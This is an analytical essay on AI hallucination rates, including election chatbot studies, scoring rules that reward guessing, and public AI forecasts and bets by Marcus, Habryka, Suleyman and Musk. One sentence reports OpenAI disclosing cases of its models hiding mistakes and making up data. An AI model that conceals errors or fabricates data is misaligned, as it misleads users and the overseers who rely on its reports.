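NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard in 2023 with false stories already circulating online. The chatbots spread them 80% to 98% of the time, according to *AI gets accurate* by Crovitz, the company's co-chief executive. These results are weak evidence of how often the chatbots misled people who asked ordinary questions.

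Marcus predicted that there would be no robust solution to hallucinations in 2024. Refuting this would have required a method that worked across subjects and languages without making the model refuse most questions. Even a 90% drop in the hallucination rate would not have been enough if it came from fixes that worked only on some subjects.

For 2025, Marcus listed among his high-confidence predictions that hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI". This was almost impossible to refute, because a single example would be enough to confirm it. In February he tried Grok 3, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it described a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, that had never happened, as he wrote in Fortune (2025). His wording had become safer while the models improved.

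Bender's version has no end date. "This isn't fixable," she said in *Tech experts are starting to doubt ...*, an Associated Press story (O'Brien, 2023). "It's inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases." The second sentence narrows the first, because a mismatch depends on the use. A model that invents one fact in 20 may be fine for brainstorming but useless for medicine. Testing her claim would require a maximum error rate for each use, which she didn't give.

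A mathematical version of the claim can't turn out false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that language models commonly give every possible string some probability above zero. This includes false strings, so such a model will eventually produce one, though that could take far longer than anyone would use the model. Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argues that this kind of inevitability can't explain the errors people encounter in practice. A model that went wrong only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many questions, but no user would notice.

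### What the tests count

Researchers measure hallucination in four main ways.

| Kind of test | What the model gets | What counts as a hallucination | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | A question with one right answer | A wrong answer | Errors in long answers |
| Summaries | A document | A statement that the document doesn't support | Errors already in the document |
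| Citations | A question and a request for sources | A source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | False statements with no source attached |
| Professional and everyday use | Questions that people really ask | Anything a knowledgeable checker finds wrong | Whatever the checker can't verify |

The way language models get citations wrong can change. In 2023 a court fined lawyers $5,000 over legal research that cited invented cases. States United's *AI and Elections* describes an early 2026 study for The New York Times, which found that Google's AI Overviews frequently made a subtler error, citing sources that didn't support the answer.

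Nobody can average these rates into one figure, partly because they are fractions of different things. If each claim in an answer has a 1% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims contains at least one false claim 18% of the time. The model's hallucination rate is then 1% or 18%, depending on whether the tester counts claims or answers.

A model's error rate also depends on whether the questions it declined to answer are counted. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, marks each response as right, wrong or not attempted. A small version of GPT-5 got 26% of all questions wrong, but it attempted only 48% of them, so it was wrong on 54% of those it tried.

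Measured error rates also depend on the choice of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests for hallucinations on cases that users had flagged. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but error rates on such cases should be well above those in everyday use.

Tests of chatbots on elections have found very different error rates. The AI Democracy Projects (2024) put election questions to five models, and PBS reports that Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong. When testers asked whether Californians could vote by text message, Meta's Llama 2 described a service that doesn't exist. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. Another test from the same weeks found an error rate of 14%. The questions, products and grading rules all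 differed, so these figures don't show whether chatbots improved between 2024 and 2026, or by how much.

### Voting questions in October 2026

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI products. Researchers asked them common voter questions about candidates and voting rules in 63 close races, using the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead voters into mistakes such as missing a deadline. In one example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

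Products varied widely around the average. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the other four were wrong or outdated about 7% of the time on average. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

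Across all the questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of these. Again assuming that each product gave the same number of answers, the other five made a clear error in slightly under 2% of theirs. That is among the better figures of 2026 for questions people actually ask, though it excludes answers that were misleading but not plainly false.

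Some of the bad answers probably came from the chatbots' sources rather than being made up. For example, a chatbot that accurately repeats a county's web page from the last election gives the voter a false date. This counts as a hallucination if the word means any false statement presented as fact, but the way to fix it is to choose better sources.

### The same test on successive models

Comparisons are more useful when one tester gives the same test to an older and a newer model. OpenAI's PersonQA is a set of factual questions about public figures, and NewsGuard regularly checks whether ten leading chatbots repeat false claims from the news. For the release of GPT-5, OpenAI also ran models with web search on typical ChatGPT prompts and counted the responses with at least one factual error.

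| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, wrong answers | o1: 16% | o3: 33%; o4-mini: 48% |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | o4-mini: 75% | GPT-5-thinking-mini: 26% |
| Typical ChatGPT prompts, responses with an error | GPT-4o: 20.6%; o3: 22% | GPT-5 with reasoning: 4.8% |
| NewsGuard, false claims repeated | August 2024: 18% | August 2025: 35% |

In both tests where results got worse, the share of questions that went unanswered also fell. On PersonQA, o3 gave more right answers than o1 (59% against 47%) as well as more wrong ones, because it declined to answer much less often. The chatbots in NewsGuard's test declined to respond to 31% of the prompts in 2024 and to none in 2025. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites NewsGuard's two rates and rightly treats them as a warning to voters, but the chatbots also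 corrected more of the false claims than before.

o3 was better than o1 in most respects but made twice as many false statements about people. Critics who expected hallucination to persist despite more training could fairly cite that result in spring 2025. By August, GPT-5's results had made the increase look more like a side effect of how OpenAI had trained o3 than a limit of reasoning models.

### Why guessing pays

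*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, gives the best-known explanation for this pattern. The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. A large model learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. Kalai and colleagues use a statistical result, going back to Alan Turing, that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of such facts wrong after this stage. The model has learned what a birthday looks like, so it fills the gaps with plausible dates. Unlike LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, this one doesn't depend on the model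 writing one token at a time.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but according to the second part of the explanation, it often doesn't because many tests reward guessing. Suppose a test counts only right answers and asks for 1,000 birthdays that the model doesn't know. If the model says "I don't know" every time, it scores zero. If it guesses every time, it gets about three right by luck and about 997 wrong, but it ranks higher on the leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore train them to guess.

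They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so answering with 80% confidence loses a point on average.

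*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, gives SimpleQA results for two small models. Readers can use these to calculate what each model would score under different rules.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions if errors cost nothing | 24 | 22 |
| If an error costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |
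| If an error costs 9 points | −651 | −212 |

The older model wins under the usual scoring, which counts only right answers, but loses badly once errors carry more than a small penalty. The newer model gave two fewer right answers per 100 questions and 49 fewer wrong ones, which most users would strongly prefer. The ranking also reverses on PersonQA, where o3 beats o1 by 12 points if only right answers count but loses by 5 if each error subtracts a point.

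Both models score below zero in the last two rows of the table, so a program that answers "I don't know" to every question would beat them. This comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had told the models about a penalty, and SimpleQA is hard for small models without web search. OpenAI notes that some models now answer nearly every SimpleQA question correctly.

### How far the explanation goes

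Kalai and colleagues' account explains how o3 could be both more capable and less truthful than o1, but it doesn't prove that leaderboards caused the problem. OpenAI says that tests don't directly cause hallucinations, and outsiders can't see how much weight its developers gave to any score.

A model also has to recognize when it doesn't know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that scoring encourages guessing, but argues that gaps in the data and more basic limits guarantee some hallucinations however models are scored. It also argues that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. GPT-5-thinking-mini's result supports the claim about overestimation, since it skipped about half the questions and still got most of the others wrong.

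However, Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from the GPT-4 report in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterward. The model's confidence therefore carried at least some information about which answers were correct, and later training made that information less usable.

Kalai and colleagues also dispute the claim that hallucinations can't be eliminated. They describe a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have completed just the first stage of training. Kalai and Vempala had proved their result about such models two years earlier, so the two papers don't conflict, though their titles suggest they do.

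Few people would call that program a language model or pay for it. In the voting study, 32% of the Spanish-language answers were a refusal, an error message or nothing at all, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A voter who gets no answer hasn't been misled but still doesn't know the deadline. The claim worth testing is that a model can answer nearly everything people want to know and almost never be wrong, and no one has built such a model.

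### Forecasts that hallucinations would end

Optimists predicted that models would stop hallucinating. The boldest of these forecasts is known only from Marcus, a critic. In *Generative AI's most prominent skeptic doubles down* (2025), he recalls that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet him any amount that hallucinations would go away in three months. Marcus says he proposed $100,000 and Hoffman declined. Hallucinations continued past those three months, so the forecast was wrong if Hoffman made it.

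Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, wrote in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against this. He then reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as the model still being wrong 20% of the time. Marcus objected that nobody can use a source of news or medical information that makes things up that often.

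Suleyman was wrong in the ordinary sense of his words. Under the 20% definition, whether he was right depends on the test and on whether "by 2025" means the start or the end of the year. On typical ChatGPT prompts, GPT-4o, the standard model at the start of 2025, narrowly missed the threshold at 20.6%, and GPT-5 came in well under it in August. The leading chatbots exceeded it on NewsGuard's test that same month, at 35%, and GPT-5-thinking-mini exceeded it on SimpleQA, at 26%. In *Agents of action*, Suleyman later forecast that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate" in 2025, which was true but much easier to get right.

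Crovitz predicted that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up. The words "begin to" make this nearly as hard to refute as "continue to haunt". His company's figure rose from 18% to 35% the following year, though it is an unreliable measure of progress for the reason given above. The headline of Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024) means only that the problem could be solved, not that anyone would solve it. A columnist in TechRadar's *Hallucinations are dropping in ChatGPT* agreed with a friend that AI will "eventually" stop hallucinating. Neither that prediction nor Bender's "isn't fixable" has a deadline, so there is no particular date on which one could be judged right and the other wrong.

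In November 2025, traders on the play-money prediction market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* put the chance at 8%.

### Which wordings held

All three of Marcus's dated forecasts were right. GPT-4's hallucinations were common and easy to induce. Nobody found a robust solution in 2024; o4-mini, released in April 2025, still answered three-quarters of SimpleQA's questions wrongly. Hallucinations persisted in 2025, and OpenAI wrote that September that they remained "a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

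Language models have continued to present false statements as fact. Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data. In late 2026, false statements were common in some products, but it is doubtful that they were common in others. Wrong answers to one in three questions about voting are common by any standard, but clear errors in 2% of answers are not, at least for a reader who doesn't rely on every answer.

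A forecast that false statements will persist, or even become a bigger problem, can be correct even if the rate falls. If the share of answers with a false statement drops from 20% to 5% while people ask 12 times as many questions, the number of such answers triples. A judge who keeps seeing invented cases in court filings notices the total, while someone deciding whether to check a single answer needs the rate for that product and that kind of question. Of the forecasters quoted here, only Suleyman gave a number, which became public because Marcus had offered to bet.

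## Why two people score the same list differently

On March 10, 2024, Marcus posted seven short predictions for that year. He reviewed them at the turn of the year in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* and found all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. At Marcus's request, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI forecasters, scored the same list and gave it 3.25 out of 7. They disagreed about few of the facts, and most of the gap comes from how each interpreted the wording of the predictions.

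### The two scorecards

Habryka scored each prediction from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A "moat" is an advantage that protects a company from its competitors.

| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4 level models | Right: there are now many | 0.35: there are more than 20, from more than 10 companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5) | Right: GPT-5 never arrived, and changes were incremental | 0: reasoning models were a massive advance |
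| Price wars | Right | 1: true enough, though he had expected fiercer competition |
| Very little moat for anyone | Right | 0.8: unclear, since the leading companies stayed in the lead |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | 1: no need to argue |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right: far less than most people expected | 0: among the fastest adoptions of any technology |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Right: modest at best, leaving out chipmakers | 0.1: Nvidia's profits are enormous, and few companies share the money |

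The predictions about a massive advance, adoption and profits account for 2.9 of the 3.75 points separating the two scores. Habryka thought someone could reasonably argue for a total of 4, but that 5 would be a stretch.

A commentator who posts as lhl scored the first four predictions as one right, one wrong and two half right, or 2 out of 4. Habryka's total for the same four was close, at 2.15, but they gave the same score to only one prediction, the one about a massive advance.

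The prediction of price wars shows how they could differ on the others. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, wrote that prices had crashed. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in December 2023 and $2.50 for the better GPT-4o a year later. lhl gave the prediction only half a point, because prices had come down in steps rather than in a frenzy and the best models cost about as much as before. Willison was tracking the price of a fixed level of ability, while lhl was tracking the price of the best model on sale.

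Totals also depend on the rule for partial credit. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with forecasts for the coming year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial hit earns half a point. Habryka's score of 3.25 would be 2 without partial credit.

### Stating the opposite

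Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two fitted 2024 better. The opposite of "no robust solution to hallucinations" is that somebody found one, which is plainly false, so Marcus gets the point. Writing out the opposite of "7–10 models" as "fewer than 7 or more than 10" makes a scorer notice that the prediction has an upper limit.

Asking whether anyone would defend the opposite of a prediction is a good habit, and it works best before the prediction's deadline. If nobody would, the prediction is too safe to be worth much.

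Comparing a prediction with its opposite works badly when the wording is vague, because the scorer has to invent the opposite. As the opposite of "modest" adoption, Habryka wrote that adoption would be either close to zero or among the most rapid of any technology in US history. That leaves out outcomes such as large adoption that breaks no records. It also switches from how much companies use AI to how fast their use is growing. A commenter cited a Census Bureau survey in which adoption by firms was growing at 78% a year. At that rate, a technology used by 4% of firms would reach 7% a year later, so its use would be growing very fast but still be fairly modest.

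Habryka made a better argument about the same item, saying that if AI's spread in 2024 counted as modest, he couldn't think of any technology whose spread wouldn't count. A prediction of modest adoption can't be wrong if "modest" fits every case, so Marcus needed to say how much adoption would have been more than modest.

A simple way to prevent these disagreements is to write each prediction and its opposite so that together they cover every possible outcome, and to have the forecaster approve the opposite before the year begins.

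### How many models were "GPT-4 level"?

Marcus didn't define "GPT-4 level", and the count of such models depends almost entirely on the definition. Two people can therefore score his "7–10" differently, even though it looks like the most precise prediction on the list.

Habryka used a list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation went into training each model. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25, so a model could make the list with about half of GPT-4's training computation. Raising the threshold to GPT-4's figure leaves only eight of the 20 models Habryka names, plus three with no estimate.

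| What to count | Number at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Models Habryka names with at least GPT-4's estimated training computation | 8, plus 3 without an estimate |
| Developers other than OpenAI on lhl's list | 9 |
| Organizations with a model ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers | 18 |
| All the models Habryka names | 20 |
| Models ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena | 70 |

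The first two counts fall within the range Marcus predicted, and the others fall far outside it. Computation is also a rough guide to ability. Epoch AI's estimates of computation from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that Claude 3 Opus used less computation than GPT-4, but Willison counts Claude 3 Opus among the models that beat GPT-4.

Marcus defended the prediction as right about the direction of change. He said there had been only about two GPT-4-level models, and people were surprised when he said they would become widespread. Willison's account partly supports him, since no other company had beaten GPT-4 by December 2023, but Google and Anthropic had both done so by the time Marcus posted his list in March 2024. A commenter added that people in his circle had expected dozens of such models since mid-2023, based on how many chips Nvidia planned to make,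 so 7–10 sounded low to them.

So the two audiences disagreed about whether the number was bold or timid. As the commenter pointed out, Marcus would have been clearly right if he had predicted "7+". He was right that many other models would reach GPT-4's level, but his range can't be scored without choosing a definition for him, so it shouldn't count for or against him.

### No GPT-5, but o1 and o3

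The prediction of "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" can be read two ways. The words in parentheses either define a massive advance, so that only an impressive GPT-5 would count, or give the most likely example of one. For most ways 2024 could have gone, both readings would give the same score. An impressive GPT-5 would have made the prediction false on either reading, and a year with nothing new would have made it true. The readings give different scores only if a big advance arrives under another name.

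Habryka thinks it did. OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o at mathematics, and o3's results on Chollet's puzzles followed in December. Chollet called o3 a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The change also lasted, and Willison (2025) called reasoning a signature feature of models from nearly every other major lab.

Some readers sided with Marcus. One had tried reasoning models and found that they failed in much the same ways as other models. Another pointed out that the December 2024 version of o3 was not the model the public got in 2025, so nobody outside OpenAI knew how good it had been. That is a fair reason to leave out o3, but not o1, which people could already use in 2024.

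Marcus had his own argument for judging by the name. The day after the o3 announcement, he wrote in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* that if o3 were robust across most problems, OpenAI "would have called it GPT-5". On this view the name is evidence, because OpenAI knows its model better than anyone and was saving the name for something special. But in August 2025 OpenAI gave the name to a product that many people found underwhelming, so its absence in 2024 is weak evidence of how much models had improved that year.

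A commenter made the same point by imagining that OpenAI had called one of its reasoning models GPT-5 in 2024 and nothing else had changed. The prediction would then have been false instead of true.

When a prediction has two fair readings, each gets its own verdict. Marcus's "No GPT-5" was right, but his "No massive advance" was wrong for mathematics and programming and arguable for everything else. Anyone who needs a single score could reasonably give half a point, as one commenter suggested, because a 0 or a 1 would ignore half of what Marcus wrote.

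### Did everyone expect GPT-5?

Marcus called Habryka's review uncharitable, and the zero on this item annoyed him most. "Practically everybody thought GPT-5 was imminent", he replied. He said he had taken a risk with his prediction and used GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick, but Habryka was giving him no credit for it.

Forecasting markets kept a record of what people thought, and commenters looked it up.

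| When people were asked | What they expected |
|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | 2–7% chance of GPT-5 by the end of 2023 |
| January 2024 | 76% chance of GPT-5 before January 2025; typical guess September 2024 |
| May 2024 | Typical guess December 2024 |
| September 2024 | 23% chance before January 2025 |

The last figure comes from a play-money market question, *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* OpenAI announced GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023).

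Marcus was partly right. When he posted his list in March, most forecasters probably still thought GPT-5 would come out that year, and he predicted it would not. But "imminent" is too strong when the typical guess was September, and "practically everybody" is too strong when market prices implied about a one-in-four chance that he was right. Habryka was partly right too. He doubted that people in late 2023 had expected GPT-5 within a few months, and market prices implied very little chance of its release that year. He also thought the end of 2024 would have been an aggressive guess, but that was what most forecasters expected in January.

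The bigger problem is that Marcus didn't just predict that there would be no GPT-5. He added "or disappointing GPT-5", which gave him a second way to be right. Let g be the chance that GPT-5 comes out during the year and d the chance that it disappoints if it does. The chance that the parenthesis comes true is

(1 − g) + g × d

With g at 76%, "no GPT-5" alone had a 24% chance of being right, which made it a risky prediction. If d was 50%, adding "or disappointing" raised the chance to 62%. With g at 50%, roughly the May figure, and the same d, the combined prediction had a 75% chance.

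A d of 50% is a guess, but a reasonable one. OpenAI's next big model, GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025 and was widely seen as disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Had OpenAI released it two months earlier as GPT-5, Marcus could still have claimed that his prediction was right. He deserves credit for doubting the release date, but much less than if he had simply predicted "no GPT-5 in 2024".

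### "Modest", twice

The two predictions that use the word "modest" are about business, but their wording problems are just as common in predictions about what models can do.

Marcus predicted "modest profits, split 7–10 ways" without specifying whose profits. Habryka counted Nvidia, which he said earned more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on their operations. Marcus meant companies that make models, and said Habryka was inventing his own definition. Most of the commenters who discussed this agreed with Marcus, and "split 7–10 ways" does seem to refer to the 7–10 models at the top of his list. But Marcus also wrote in his review that most of these companies had lost money, so they did not make the modest profits he predicted. He fixed both problems in his list for 2025, predicting that profits from AI models would be "modest or nonexistent" and that chipmakers would do well.

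The prediction of "modest lasting corporate adoption" is ambiguous. Habryka read it as adoption that would be both modest and lasting, which a rush of companies into AI would make false. It can also mean that only a modest amount of the adoption would last, in which case it fails only if many companies are still using AI later. Marcus evidently meant something like this, since he replied that many corporations had tried AI but that "proofs of concept are not adoption". Habryka granted that the second reading gave Marcus a better case.

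Nobody could have settled the second reading on December 31, 2024, because it takes time to find out what lasts, but Marcus scored it as correct that week. One commenter suggested a test that a scorer could apply within the year instead: a company that tries a robot in one warehouse, extends it to most of the building and then starts on a second has probably adopted it, while a company still running its first small trial hasn't.

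### The list for 2025

The post in which Marcus graded 2024 also contains 25 predictions for 2025, labeled high, medium or low confidence. Ten are mainly about what AI systems can do.

| Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial general intelligence | High | True |
| No system solves more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage | High | True |
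| Lack of reliability will "continue to haunt" generative AI | High | True |
| So will hallucinations | High | True |
| So will "reasoning flubs" | High | True |
| Agents "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases" | High | True of general agents; disputed for programming |
| No humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie | High | True |
| o3 works reliably in some areas but not in others | High | True |
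| OpenAI's video generator, Sora, still has trouble with physics | Medium | True |
| Possibly still no "GPT-5 level" model | Low | True of GPT-5's reception; otherwise it depends on the comparison |

The o3 item refers to three predictions that Marcus made an hour before OpenAI's announcement. Two were about the announcement itself, that people would be amazed and that the public wouldn't get to try the model yet. Both had already come true when he put them on a list for 2025, so the table includes only the third.

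This is a very good record, even without a generous reading of the predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* independently marks the Brundage tasks item as correct and finds that most of the 2025 forecasts it checked had overestimated AI. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of that year.

The record also covers mostly easy questions. Three of the eight high-confidence items predict that some problem will "continue to haunt" AI. Habryka's method shows the weakness of these items, since the opposite of the third is that by the end of 2025 models would no longer make reasoning mistakes worth mentioning, and hardly anyone was predicting that. A reader who collected such forecasts noticed that people who expected rapid progress either agreed with Marcus's items or found them too poorly defined to dispute. Much of the 2025 list predicted only that problems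 would persist, so it avoided the kind of argument that the 2024 list started by naming amounts.

The prediction about agents was riskier, since technology executives were promising that agents would transform office work that year. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, reports that no other kind of work got an equivalent of the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. In one case, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website. Marcus was right about agents of that kind. Whether he was right about programming depends on whether it counts as a "very narrow use case", a phrase that doesn't fit a whole profession well. Even in programming, METR put the 80% time horizon of the best Claude model of late 2025 at under half an hour. "Far from reliable" is defensible if someone needs an 80% success rate, but much harder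 to defend if 50% is enough.

For the low-confidence item, Marcus did define his terms. A "GPT-5 level" model meant a huge, across-the-board leap "as judged by community consensus". OpenAI released a GPT-5 in August, but the consensus was unfavorable, so the prediction came true by that standard. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company "totally screwed up" the release.

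But whether GPT-5 was a leap depends on which earlier model it is compared with, and many disappointed users were probably comparing it with o3, which was four months old. Marcus compared new models with GPT-4, and expected them to be only "incrementally better" outside areas where companies could generate good training data. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 34 times as long as GPT-4's. He could answer that software is one of the areas he excluded. It is harder to exclude ordinary ChatGPT questions, on which GPT-5 with reasoning made factual errors in about a quarter as many responses as GPT-4o. Because his prediction says "could", it can't strictly be false, and he was right to give it his lowest label.

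At the end of 2025, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He didn't say which one had failed, and he gave no count for the medium- and low-confidence ones. His 94% success rate fits if "high confidence" meant about 95%, but he was too cautious if it meant 75%. Because he attached no percentages, readers can check only whether his high-confidence predictions came true more often than the rest. Only one medium-confidence and one low-confidence prediction were about abilities, which is too few for that comparison.

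### Two predictions rewritten

Both scorers would have had to agree about 2024 if Marcus had written two of his predictions differently. In place of "7–10 GPT-4 level models":

> On December 31, 2024, at least seven organizations other than OpenAI will have a model ranked above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena.

Willison counted 17 models, so the reworded prediction is true. It keeps what Marcus says he meant, that such models would become widespread, and removes the upper limit that lost him most of the point. If he had wanted the limit, he could have added "and no more than ten", and both scorers would have had to mark the prediction false.

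The "massive advance" needs two predictions, because Marcus put two into it. People who write questions for forecasters had already dealt with the problem of the name. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023) accepts a model with another name as long as it is the successor to GPT-4. The play-money market required OpenAI to make clear that it was the model everyone had been expecting. Using the market's rule:

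> During 2024, OpenAI will not publicly release a model that it calls GPT-5 or describes as the one people expected to be called GPT-5. No model publicly available by December 31, 2024 will solve more than half of the 2024 AIME problems with one try at each and no tools.

The first is true, and it would have been an impressive call in January, with 76% against him. The second is false, because o1 solved 74%. Marcus could fairly object that one mathematics exam doesn't measure an advance across the board. He could have defined a massive advance as passing a stated score on four of five named tests in different subjects. But he would have had to pick the tests in March, before he knew that the year's biggest gains would come in mathematics and programming.

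## Bets with fixed tasks, judges and deadlines

Marcus and Habryka argued over wording that neither had agreed to in advance. Bettors have to settle the terms first, and the odds they accept give some indication of how sure they are. But they will bet only on a prediction they disagree about, which may not be the one they care about most.

### The bet Alexander turned down

In June 2022, Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of GPT-4's failures within a day if they had unrestricted access and the model had basically the same architecture as before. He named no stakes and left the terms open to negotiation.

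Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many problems. Marcus had allowed that GPT-4 might be much better, making fewer glaring errors per attempt and requiring three paragraphs of prompt to break instead of one. He also didn't say how many examples counted as "lots". If a model is wrong 5% of the time, two people who try 200 prompts in a day will find about ten failures, so Marcus might have won against a model that got 95% of his hardest questions right.

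Alexander and Marcus disagreed about whether GPT models would stop improving. Alexander pointed out that Marcus agreed each GPT had been better than the last but couldn't name a kind of reasoning problem that later ones would never solve. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He used this result, though it came from only one child, to argue that a low score doesn't prove a mind lacks a world model. He published his own forecasts instead of betting.

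| Alexander's forecast, June 2022 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and can perhaps beat a ten-year-old at it | 66% |
| The first system that most people accept as artificial general intelligence (AGI) descends from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
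| The same, without a shift toward neurosymbolic parts that people add deliberately | 66% |
| The same, with no further paradigm shift beyond the bare minimum | 40% |

The first has almost certainly come true, and the second probably has, since the best models now get at least 96% of deliberately easy questions right. The real dispute is over the other three, which nobody can score until people agree that AGI has arrived and what counts as a paradigm shift. Marcus had offered a bet on the part of the argument that was easy to settle, and the two of them agreed on that part.

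The condition about architecture would also have caused trouble, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's architecture secret, as Marcus complained in *Communications of the ACM*. If Alexander had accepted the bet and lost, he could have argued that it was void. His bet with Vitor on image models, which he explains in *My Bet*, had no such condition.

### Five tasks for Elon Musk

Marcus had made a better-defined offer at the end of May 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

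1. Watch a movie and say accurately what is going on.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, including things the text only implies.
3. Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
5. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Musk would win if AI completed three of the tasks. Marcus staked $100,000, and others who shared his doubts soon brought the total to $500,000, as Marcus (2022) reported in an article with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa. Musk did not reply.

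In June 2024, Marcus added that a single system had to do all three of the tasks needed to beat his challenge. He was free to change the terms because nobody had accepted them, but the addition makes the challenge harder to beat. Anyone who scores the five tasks in 2029 should give separate verdicts for the 2022 and 2024 wordings.

Marcus offered Musk a larger bet in April 2024, after Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus (2024) put up $1 million, and a backer, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. Because Musk's claim covered every kind of intellectual work, they could have won by showing one piece of such work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. On a prediction market about the offer, 93% expected Musk not to take it.

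In August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet another $1 million and again got no answer. An unanswered offer is weak evidence that the forecaster doesn't mean what he says, and no evidence about AI. It is even weaker evidence in Musk's case, because he is so rich that he would hardly notice the money.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

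On December 30, 2024, Marcus agreed to a bet with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

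Let p be the chance that AI can do eight. Brundage breaks even when

p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000

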